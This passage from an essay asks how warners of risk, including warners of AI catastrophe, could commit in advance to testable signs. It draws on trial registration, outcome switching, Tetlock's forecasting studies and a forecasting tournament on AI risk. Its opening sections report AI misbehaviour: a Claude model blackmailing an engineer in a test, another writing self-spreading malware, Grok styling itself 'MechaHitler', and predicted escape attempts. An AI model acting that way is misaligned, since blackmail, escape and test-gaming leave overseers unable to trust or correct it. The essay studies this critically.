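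David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, warned in 2018 that the hull of the company's submersible could fail in milliseconds, too quickly for monitoring to give a usable alarm. But he could still name a test, a scan of the hull for flaws, and he refused to authorise crewed dives until it was done. People who expect no early signs of danger from AI can likewise make testable claims about the mechanism they fear, the assumptions in their argument, or how weaker systems will behave.

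The proposed mechanism is that training produces unintended aims. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to committing to a prediction about this in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, where they compare their theory of "alien drives" with the theory that AI is easy to make nice. They argue that the theories' predictions should differ in strange and high-pressure situations. Their examples from 2025 include an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that tried to write self-spreading malware, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are distinctly human, since Hitler was a human being. If a system that merely imitates people is nearly as likely to behave this way as one with alien drives, the likelihood ratio for such cases is close to that in the 35-to-30 example.

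Stranger behaviour would better distinguish the two theories. S.K. points to an obsession with spirals in OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. But they chose their examples after the events and did not say beforehand how many such cases their theory required or how few would count against it. Human drives would not be much comfort either, because, as another reader on the EA Forum observed, a superintelligent person with selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

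In one of the most famous cases, a test has a Claude model find out that an engineer is having an affair. According to *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* (2026), an investor's newsletter, the model threatened to expose him in 96% of trials. Anthropic then worked out the cause, retrained its models, and reported in May 2026 that every Claude model scored zero after the fix. The original result was already weak evidence about ordinary use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers.

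The zero score is modest evidence for the optimists' view. If such a fix had a 95% chance of working if the warning were wrong and an 80% chance if it were right, credence in the warning would fall from 20% to about 17%. The newsletter concluded that alignment gets easier as AI becomes more intelligent, which is close to the lesson Bostrom imagined people would draw before the treacherous turn. A reassuring test result is also weaker evidence when the system can recognise the test.

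Other research supports the idea that developers get roughly what they train for. *AI #168* (2026) describes three studies in which removing bad examples from the training data helped a little at most, while adding good examples, labelled as good, helped a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that current methods can train only "nice surface behavior". To test that, both sides would have to agree on a situation unlike anything in the training data and write down how they expect the system to act in it.

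A warner who predicts no early signs can also commit in advance to tests of the warning's assumptions. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three premises that the book defends at length and two that it barely defends. One testable assumption is that safety methods which work on weak systems will fail on strong ones. Suppose a warner gives a 60% chance that today's fixes will still work on the next three generations of models if the warning is right, and 90% if it is wrong. Success would lower a 20% credence in the warning to 14%, and failure would raise it to 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares give no such figures in these supplements.

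Yudkowsky and Soares are most cautious about what the behaviour of weaker systems shows. They write that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence, because AIs may redesign themselves or a new kind of AI may replace the current one. That limits what good behaviour today can prove, and it must also limit the value of their 2025 examples. They predict that AIs will try harder and more competently to escape and that the public will treat each attempt as old news, but they give no dates. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, they also advise people who are not fully convinced to build the means to pause AI later if more evidence of a threat appears. Anyone who takes that advice will have to decide in advance what evidence would be enough, because Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the evidence to be clear when it comes.

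## What medical trial registration and registered reports show

For about twenty years, researchers who test new drugs have had to say in advance what evidence will count. Enough trials have gone through the process for outsiders to measure how well it works.

A trial usually measures many outcomes, so researchers who pick the main one after seeing the results have the same advantage as someone who warns of a risk and later reports only the sign that appeared. If a heart drug does nothing and researchers track ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance of at least one apparent success is about 40%.

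### What goes into a registry

The main American registry is ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website that grew out of a 1997 law. Before enrolling the first patient, researchers create an entry with the trial's purpose, design, locations, rules for who may take part, and primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the measure that decides whether the treatment worked. A useful entry includes how and when staff will measure it, such as by counting deaths from heart disease within five years of enrolling. The site dates the entry and gives it a number, which the paper later cites. Researchers may edit the entry, but the site keeps the earlier versions so that anyone can compare them.

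Journal editors were the first to enforce registration widely. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run several leading journals, announced that those journals would publish a trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 only if its researchers had registered it before the first patient joined. In 2007 the US Congress required most drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase to be registered within 21 days of enrolling their first patient. The law also requires many trials to post their results within a year of completion, and it provides for daily fines for violations.

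Comparing the finished paper with its registry entry falls mostly to editors and peer reviewers. *RegCheck* (2026), which describes an AI tool for making the comparison, cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers had looked at the registry.

### How journals review a registered report

A registry cannot make a journal publish a dull result. Some journals, especially in psychology, therefore offer registered reports, which they review in two stages. In the first, researchers submit their question, method and analysis plan before collecting any data, so reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better measure while the plan can still change. If the plan satisfies the reviewers, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results.

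The authors then run the study and submit the full paper. The reviewers check that the authors followed the plan, labelled any extra analyses as unplanned, and drew conclusions that the data support. The reviewers are not allowed to reject the paper for a disappointing result.

### Fewer successes

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Each was funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and cost more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, while all of the later ones had.

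Twelve of the 25 later trials did find a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in almost half of the trials, close to the earlier rate.

But other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which leaves a new drug less room to help, and the institute became directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher comparisons as an explanation, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, but they accept that their study cannot show that registration caused the fall. Benefits on deaths from all causes also became rarer, from 5 of 24 trials to at most 1 of 25. Because that measure is hard to redefine, the drop suggests causes other than registration, though so small a change could be due to chance.

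According to their list of start dates, 18 of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. The registry is therefore very unlikely to have shaped the design of those trials, although it could still have limited what their authors chose to report.

The gap in psychology is as wide. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. The data supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

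The 96% success rate in ordinary papers is suspicious even without the comparison to registered reports. Suppose a typical study has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, only 90% should have succeeded. With the same error rates, the 44% success rate in registered reports implies that about 46% of their hypotheses were true. If the ordinary papers started from equally good hypotheses, they must have reported success for at least 93% of the false ones. A reported success would then be at most 1.08 times as likely for a true hypothesis as for a false one, compared with 18 times as likely in the registered reports.

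That calculation assumes both groups tested equally plausible ideas, and they probably did not. Authors chose the format themselves, and those who doubt a hypothesis have the most to gain from a promise to publish. *Registered Reports*, an early article, recommended the format partly because journals gave researchers little reason to repeat old studies or report negative results. Studies that repeat doubtful findings will fail more often, however carefully people run them.

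Pre-registration without a promise to publish has a weaker record. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 psychology studies with a badge or prize for pre-registration with 193 related studies that had no registered plan. They expected fewer positive results in the pre-registered studies but did not find them. Researchers had again chosen whether to register, so the comparison cannot show that registration does nothing. It suggests that much of the difference seen in registered reports comes from the review of the plan and the journal's promise to publish, neither of which a lone warner posting predictions on a website would have.

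### Outcome switching

A registry entry helps only if researchers stick to it or admit when they don't. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a review from November 2026, defines outcome switching as a mismatch between the outcomes researchers specified in advance and those they later report. They may drop the registered primary outcome, change when they measure it, demote it to secondary, or promote another in its place.

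Ben Goldacre, a doctor at Oxford, led a project called COMPare that looked for undeclared changes to trials' planned outcomes as the results were published. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015. They compared each paper with the plan written before the trial began, and counted a change as correct if the paper declared it. They found that 58 trials (87%) needed a correction. The papers properly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that they were new.

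The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. All five journals endorse reporting guidelines that require authors to declare changes, yet the *New England Journal* replied that it uses its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

COMPare had no unregistered trials for comparison, so it cannot show whether registration reduces outcome switching. Goldacre and colleagues also did not judge whether each change misled readers, and a missing secondary outcome may matter little. But they could find the discrepancies only because the trials' plans were public. They added two outcomes to their own study after it began and declared both.

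Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the problem persists, and how large it looks depends on which version of the plan people check. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19*, published in July 2025, examined 122 drug trials. Of these, 71% changed a primary outcome between the first registry entry and the last, but only 7% did so between the last entry and the paper. Someone who compared the papers with only the latest entries would therefore have missed most of the changes.

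In *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026) used the registry's version history to examine 54 trials. They found important changes to primary outcomes in 48%, such as adding an outcome, removing one or changing how it was measured. Including smaller changes raises the figure to 94%, but the most common change was a clearer definition of an outcome, which may be harmless. More worryingly, 61% of the trials with changes had recorded them after collecting the primary data, and a further 37% after publication. Only 6% disclosed a change in the paper.

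Many changes to a trial are legitimate. Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*, counted 846 changes of method in 100 publicly funded British trials. Reasons included the pandemic, poor recruitment and advice from oversight committees. But the documents gave a reason for only 24% of the changes, and only a third of the changes to outcomes appeared in the registry. Readers need to know why and when a change was made to judge whether it was justified or just suited the researchers.

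Psychologists and sports scientists also depart from their plans. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (May 2026) found that more than two-thirds of the pre-registered sports science articles it examined reported hypotheses that were not in their plans. It also cites a check of 201 pre-registered papers with public peer reviews, in which only 18% of reviewers or editors had mentioned the registration.

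### The Protzko retraction

In 2023 the psychologist John Protzko and 16 colleagues, several of them leading advocates of pre-registration, published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that seemed to show that the practice works well. Four laboratories had tried to replicate 16 new findings, and 86% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers attributed this to careful methods, including pre-registration, and stated that they had registered the paper's analyses in advance.

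*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, by Bak-Coleman and Devezer, reports that the registered plan described a different study from the one published. The project was meant to test a "decline effect", the idea that merely investigating a phenomenon makes it shrink. It found no such effect, and the published paper left that result mostly to its supplement. The replication rate in the published paper's title came from measures and analyses that were not in the plan.

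The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice, quoted in Jessica Hullman's *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), cites "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim" among other faults. Hullman, who reviewed the case for the journal, came away doubting that practices such as preregistration do much to improve weak research. Collins concluded the opposite in *The preregistration halo*, arguing that a study with so many possible analyses needed a plan to constrain it.

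Both conclusions are reasonable. The plan did not stop the authors from changing the subject of the paper, and the paper passed peer review. But without the plan, the critics would have struggled to prove the change. Someone warning of a risk could likewise register a forecast that fails and then announce success on a related one, and nobody would notice unless they checked the registration.

### Whether a plan can help a weak theory

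In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Aba Szollosi and six colleagues object that a plan may test nothing of interest even if researchers follow it exactly. They reject the claim that registration fixes statistical problems, such as the risk of false positives from running many tests. They argue that a test is informative only if its statistical model closely matches the theory, so better statistics help little when the theory barely implies the prediction. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead researchers to a better theory.

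*The value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, describes a preregistered experiment that tested whether seeing inequality in everyday life affects people's support for redistribution. The result was in the opposite direction from the prediction, and the theory was loose enough to accommodate it. The post quotes a critic who asks what registration would add if researchers had made their predictions by tossing coins.

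Defenders reply that registration has a more modest purpose. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* argues that it separates planned from unplanned analyses and exposes choices researchers might not notice they are making. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a co-author of the severity paper discussed earlier, agreed with nearly all of the critics' main arguments in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*. He still thought researchers need protection from their own biases, and observed that even astrophysicists, who have strong theories, keep analysts from seeing the data too early.

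Registration stops people from exaggerating a sign's likelihood ratio by choosing the sign afterwards, but it cannot improve a sign that was equally likely whether or not the risk was real. Mercer could name particular ice shelves and the order in which they would fail because he had a theory about the temperature at which shelves fail. Someone who expects only "growing instability" could register that phrase, but almost any outcome would fit it.

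### A registry entry for a warning

If a warning were registered like a trial, its primary outcome would be the early sign by which the warner most wants to be judged, and any other signs would be secondary outcomes. If Mercer's primary outcome had been how many of his four named ice shelves would lose half their area, the spectacular collapse of Larsen B could not have counted towards it.

The deadline also needs to be set in advance, because changing when to measure is a form of outcome switching. One of the four shelves had lost half its area by 1997, and two had by 2001, so critics and admirers of the warning could each choose the year that supported their view.

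The analysis rule would contain the resolution rule and the warner's credence after each possible result. A good trial plan also covers missing data, for example when patients drop out. A warning needs a similar rule for when a satellite fails or an agency stops publishing its figures. Otherwise the warner will decide what the gap means after seeing which conclusion the other data support.

A sensible rule would allow amendments that the warner dates, explains, and makes before learning the result. Changing satellites in 1985 would be fine, but relaxing the threshold in 2007 because two of the four shelves were still mostly intact would not. If a late change is unavoidable, the warner can report the result under both the original and the amended version. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) treats departures from a plan as selective reporting, since the decision to depart may depend on the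 data, and offers statistical corrections. Readers of a warning can more simply ask whether the warner would have made the same change if the evidence had gone the other way.

The public record should be on a site that the warner does not control and that keeps every version. Someone also has to check the record. Goldacre's team spent one to seven hours checking each trial, which is a lot to expect of an unpaid reader. A funder or journal could make the check part of someone's job, and a tool such as *RegCheck* could do the first comparison.

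### The bisphenol A protocol

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, has already planned a risk assessment in roughly this way. It decided to settle its method before reassessing bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics and the linings of food cans. Small amounts of BPA can pass into food. *EFSA adapts BPA evaluation protocol after public comments* states the question as whether evidence published since 2012 supported the temporary safe limit of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day.

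EFSA's *Public consultation on draft Bisphenol A (BPA) hazard assessment protocol* (2017) asked for comments on how its experts planned to collect data, choose studies, and appraise and combine the evidence. After a public meeting, EFSA made significant changes and published the protocol in December 2017. FoodNavigator's *EFSA prepares for BPA toxicity assessment* (2017) reported that the protocol would admit human studies with only a single measurement. One sample may be a poor guide to years of exposure, and anyone who objected on those grounds could do so before knowing how much including these studies would affect the assessment's result.

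The protocol also allowed for amendments. EFSA's *Revised Bisphenol A (BPA) hazard assessment protocol* records slight revisions made while experts tested and then applied the method, and EFSA published the revised text alongside the earlier one.

In April 2023 EFSA cut the limit by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 nanograms. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the European Medicines Agency disagreed, partly over whether a change in the immune cells of mice was good enough evidence of harm to people. Agreeing on a procedure did not settle the dispute, but it helped narrow it to questions that outsiders could identify.

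The protocol gave weaker protection than a trial registry does, because many of the studies had already been published when EFSA wrote the rules. Experts who knew the literature could have guessed which rules would favour which answer. EFSA also set its method in advance but did not forecast a result, so the exercise did not test how well its experts can predict.

### Where a warning differs from a trial

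A large trial observes thousands of patients, so it can detect the effect of a treatment that prevents one death in fifty. A warning usually concerns one event, which provides much less evidence. Registering several early signs adds evidence, but less than it appears to if the signs share a cause. Researchers could also pool registered warnings from many people, as Kaplan and Irvin pooled 55 trials, and count how often the signs appeared. They would first need enough warnings written in a comparable form.

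A trial also has a control group of otherwise similar patients who do not get the drug. A warning about West Antarctica has no such comparison, because nobody can observe an Earth without carbon emissions. Whoever issues the warning therefore has to judge how likely a sign would be if the warning were wrong, or ask outside forecasters. Individual steps in a warning can sometimes have a control. For example, the glaciers behind Larsen B sped up, but their neighbours just to the south, which still had part of the shelf in front of them, did not. Randomised trials can also test some questions about AI, such as whether it helps novices with laboratory biology.

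The last difference is that a public warning is meant to change what people do, whereas registering a trial doesn't affect the patients' hearts. The warning can prevent the harm, but it can also make the named sign less reliable. If a warner says that passing a particular safety test would reassure them, a company has a reason to train its AI for that test. Trials handle a similar problem by not telling patients and doctors who received the drug. A warner could seal a prediction and reveal it later, but then nobody could use it to watch for the danger. As a compromise, the warner could publicly describe the kind of behaviour that matters and leave the exact test with a neutral body until it is run.

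## Whether experts change their minds as much as they said they would

A warner who has publicly said what would change their mind still has to change it when the result arrives. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether experts do so in a study of political forecasting that ran for almost 20 years and led to his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field (Collins, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*).

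In the 1980s, Tetlock watched liberal and conservative political advisers misjudge the Soviet Union. The liberals were sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and the conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse surprised both groups, but they found ways to explain their wrong predictions. A summary of a talk by Tetlock (2007), *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, calls this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

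### Fixing the size of the change beforehand

To measure how much experts learned, Tetlock asked them before the outcome how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, and how probable each possible outcome was if that view was right and if a rival view was right. He called these commitments reputational bets. He then used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident the experts should be in their view after each possible outcome. Once the outcome was known, he asked them again how confident they were.

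Suppose an expert has 80% credence in their own view and 20% in the rival one. They say an event has a 20% chance of happening if their own view is right and an 80% chance if the rival is. If the event happens, the odds on their own view fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so their credence should drop to 50%. If it doesn't happen, the odds rise to 16:1 and their credence should reach 94%.

Tetlock placed each expert on a scale between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many things and distrust grand theories. The names come from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. When events contradicted their predictions, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. LeCompte adds in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, that when events matched their predictions, the figures were 60% for foxes and 80%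 for hedgehogs. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

The table applies these averages to the invented expert. The last column shows a failed forecast followed by an equally informative success, and the two should cancel out.

| Who is updating | Credence after a failure | Credence after a success | Credence after a failure, then a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 94% | 80% |
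| Typical fox | 62% | 88% | 77% |
| Typical hedgehog | 74% | 91% | 88% |

Foxes are slow to learn, but about equally slow whether the evidence supports or contradicts their view. The hedgehog ends up more confident after a record that should have left their confidence unchanged. With enough mixed results, someone who updates this way could become almost certain of a view that the evidence has never favoured. Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) likewise reports more overconfidence and more clinging to old beliefs among experts who strongly preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions.

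Bayes' rule may be too strict a standard here, because the experts could have realised afterwards that their original probabilities were careless. If the invented expert decides that the event had a 60% chance after all if their view was right, their credence should fall only to 75%, almost exactly where the hedgehog stopped. Collins notes that the experts were filling in a survey with little at stake, so they probably gave many answers without much thought. But careless probabilities should need correcting about as often after a success as after a failure. Hedgehogs made most of the update that Bayes' rule required after successes but little of it after failures, which looks more like bias than correction.

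Few experts thought about the rival view unless someone asked. Collins reports that experts almost always worked out their odds as if their own interpretation were correct. The invented expert would then put the chance of the event at 20%. Their overall estimate should be 32%, a weighted average of the 20% chance if the view they favor is right and the 80% chance if the rival view is right. A warner who considers only their own view has just one of the two probabilities needed for the likelihood ratio.

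Many experts also remembered assigning higher probabilities to the outcomes that occurred than they had. LeCompte adds that they remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they were. People who believe they predicted an event have no reason to revise their views, so it helps to show them their original answers before asking what they now think.

Foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities in one exercise that had them imagine many detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts to split the question of whether Canada would break up into scenarios involving elections, referendums and economic downturns. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, as they did for the simple question, but the total averaged 158%, and 209% among foxes. After the foxes adjusted their numbers to total 100%, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. A warner who writes down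 many routes to a disaster, each with its own early signs, could make the same mistake and become more worried simply by imagining them in detail.

### The excuses and when they are good ones

LeCompte lists seven defences that experts used after their forecasts failed. Each could be true in a particular case, and someone who gave an honest warning may need to use one.

Some experts said they were wrong only about the timing. This defence is reasonable if they had spread their forecast over several dates beforehand, but much weaker if they gave the later date only after the first had passed. Some hedgehogs complained that Tetlock's questions covered too short a period and that long-term trends would vindicate them. As Collins points out, they held such different ideologies that only a few could be right about the long term.

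Others said that the event almost happened. Someone who had forecast Quebec's departure from Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. That vote is evidence, independent of the forecaster's word, that the forecast was not foolish. But a forecaster who claims credit for a near miss must also give rivals credit for theirs. Tetlock's experts wanted this credit for themselves, but almost none of them gave it to others.

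A fair way to test this defence is to rescore every forecaster as if the outcome had been different. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues did this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that they could not fully score until 2022. The questions asked which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. When the researchers counted Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan as having broken away, the errors grew slightly, and specialists still did no better than other well-educated forecasters. When they counted Iran as having acquired a nuclear weapon, the specialists' existing lead on nuclear questions grew a little. In Tetlock's earlier study, giving credit for near misses narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes, but only implausibly generous credit closed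 it.

A third group blamed an outside shock, such as an assassination or a sudden war. That excuse is valid if the shock is unrelated to the theory behind the forecast, but not if the theory implied that shocks would not matter. If an expert calls a government stable and one bad harvest brings it down, the government was not stable. Anyone warning of a risk can prevent much of this dispute by listing in advance the events that would void the forecast.

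Experts who had made conditional forecasts could say that the conditions were never met. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe this problem in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*. If a government adopts something close to the policy a forecaster described but doesn't get the predicted result, the forecaster can insist that it was not quite the same policy. Conditional predictions therefore need conditions that outsiders can check, such as Mercer's on fossil fuel use. A warning that applies "unless governments take the danger seriously" would let the warner decide afterwards whether they had.

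People who warn of a disaster that doesn't happen are most tempted to say that they made the right mistake, because it is better to be safe than sorry. This defence can justify moving people out of a valley with a 20% chance of flooding, even if the valley stays dry, but it can't justify having said that the chance was 70%. When Tetlock scored the forecasts in ways that allowed for this defence, the hedgehogs still did worse.

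Experts can warn of danger without raising constant false alarms. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of openly acquiring nuclear weapons by a certain date, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters. The specialists also missed fewer of the countries that did acquire them. In forecasts about borders, however, specialists were about as accurate as everyone else, so expertise in a subject does not guarantee good warnings about it.

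Bad luck is a fair explanation for a single miss, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Only a long record can show whether a forecaster is unlucky or overconfident, and rare disasters provide almost no record. In 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave nuclear war about a 5% chance within ten years, while other forecasters gave it 13%. The specialists scored better because no war came, but with the same reasoning they would have scored worse if one had.

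Some experts went further and said that the future is unpredictable. They may be right, but then they should also have less confidence in their next forecast. Collins observes that people who began the study believing they were good at forecasting sounded by the end as if they doubted that anyone can do it. The remaining defence, that the test was flawed, is strongest when the expert objected to the question before knowing the answer.

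Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs usually belong to political or intellectual movements whose members help them make excuses. Someone warning of a risk may therefore find it harder to admit a failed prediction if they have many followers than if they work alone.

### Agreeing on the excuses in advance

Tetlock and colleagues found the same problem in their own field. Sceptics think that forecasting politics decades ahead is futile, while those the paper calls meliorists think that skill is possible on some questions. Neither side had said how well or badly forecasters would have to do to change its mind, so sceptics could dismiss almost any success as luck, and meliorists could blame almost any failure on hurried answers or the wrong experts.

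Tetlock and colleagues proposed settling such disputes through adversarial collaboration, a method the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had developed, in which people who disagree design a study together to test their disagreement. They added that each side should first explain the other's arguments to the other's satisfaction, limit the excuses it may use later, and state how much various results would change its mind.

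One of their invented bets shows how strong such a commitment can be. The bet is on how large an advantage experts have over other forecasters on questions more than five years ahead, measured on a standard statistical scale. Sceptics expect an advantage of zero, give or take 0.1, and meliorists expect 0.2, give or take 0.15. If both sides treat their uncertainty as a bell curve, a result of 0.4 is about 800 times more probable on the meliorists' view than on the sceptics'. A sceptic who started out 95% confident in the sceptical view should then drop to about 2%.

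Few sceptics would do that after one study, and with good reason, since the study might be flawed. But they can include that possibility in the bet. If a sceptic allows a 5% chance of a flaw that would make a result of 0.4 as probable as the meliorists think it is, the ratio falls from 800 to about 20, and the sceptic's credence should drop to 49%. Setting that chance in advance limits how far the sceptic can discount the result. They don't have to abandon their view after one odd result, but they must still give up nearly half their confidence in it.

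Tetlock and colleagues suggest that, instead of forcing people to honour every bet, reviewers grade each side on how hard it resists unwelcome findings and whether it proposes new, testable ideas. A side that breaks its promise but offers a new prediction to explain why would score better than one that just refuses to change its mind. The grades would depend partly on the reviewers' judgement, since they can disagree about whether a new idea is useful or just a speculative search for supporting evidence.

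### Two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists have carried out a large adversarial collaboration to test two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network affect one another, and arises mainly towards the back of the brain's cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiments and registered their predictions, and researchers who favoured neither theory ran the experiments.

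The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, published its results in *Nature* in 2025. It had recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but the researchers found no lasting synchrony. Workspace theory predicted one burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished, but the researchers mostly did not find the second. They also found little trace in the prefrontal cortex of some features that people had consciously seen.

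Each theory also passed some of its tests. For example, activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the image, as integrated information theory had predicted. Supporters of both theories emphasised their successes, and neither side gave up its theory. After the first results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiments had tested predictions that some of its supporters had made but that did not really follow from its central ideas. These critics were using the flawed-test defence against the theory, to deny it credit for its successes.

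The collaboration established which predictions had failed, and the registered plan made the failures hard to deny. But the plan did not specify how much confidence supporters should lose after each failure. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the two camps changed their minds too little, a check that was possible with Tetlock's experts.

### What a stated criterion can enforce

A criterion named in advance cannot force people to change their beliefs, because nobody can see how confident another person is. Someone who warned of a risk could announce that their confidence had dropped to 50% and keep campaigning as though it were still 80%. The criterion also should not bind someone who later discovers a real mistake in the test, because they would then have to ignore evidence.

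Having experts say in advance how much they would change their minds can make them explain any shortfall. If an expert promised to lower an estimate from 80% to 50% and then reports 74%, readers can ask why it fell 24 points less than promised. If the expert blames an outside shock, readers can check whether it is on the list of exceptions the expert wrote beforehand. If it isn't, they can ask the expert for a new prediction that would come true only if the shock really was to blame.

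## How AI forecasters searched for questions that would settle their dispute

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked 169 people how likely AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers were to destroy humanity. Some were superforecasters, and others specialized in one of the dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first forecast alone and then debated with others of their own type. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of specialists, debated again and submitted new forecasts.

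At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI before and had to absorb them while answering a dozen other questions. The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and only one topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second attempt, an adversarial collaboration between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. One of the paper's seven authors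 was Philip Tetlock, who had found that political experts often changed their minds less than they should have, given their own estimates.

### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics had all put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended many of the people in this group. The researchers picked people who disagreed strongly, so neither group's median shows what experts or superforecasters in general believe.

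Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Pairs from opposite sides held video calls in which each summarised the other's views, and then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute.

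The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 resulting questions and about an hour on each of four. They estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers used the averaging rule to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no. The more carefully written questions therefore had all four parts of a complete commitment, including the size of the change in belief.

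The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% over the two months, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how politicians and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the result, because each side could summarise most of the other's arguments. But the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. A reader pointed out this omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary.

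Other adversarial collaborations have also produced mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked 29 scholars whether their collaboration had changed their own beliefs or their opponent's. About 34% said it had, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How to score a question

The researchers needed a way to compare cruxes before anyone knew the answers. Their first score, the value of information, measures how much one person expects to learn from an answer. It uses a quantity from information theory called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written here as D:

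D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

Suppose a scoring rule rewards forecasters with the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. D is then the number of points a person expects to gain by switching from the old credence to the new one, if the new one is right. The score averages this gain over the two possible answers:

value of information = P(yes) × D(credence if yes, credence now) + P(no) × D(credence if no, credence now)

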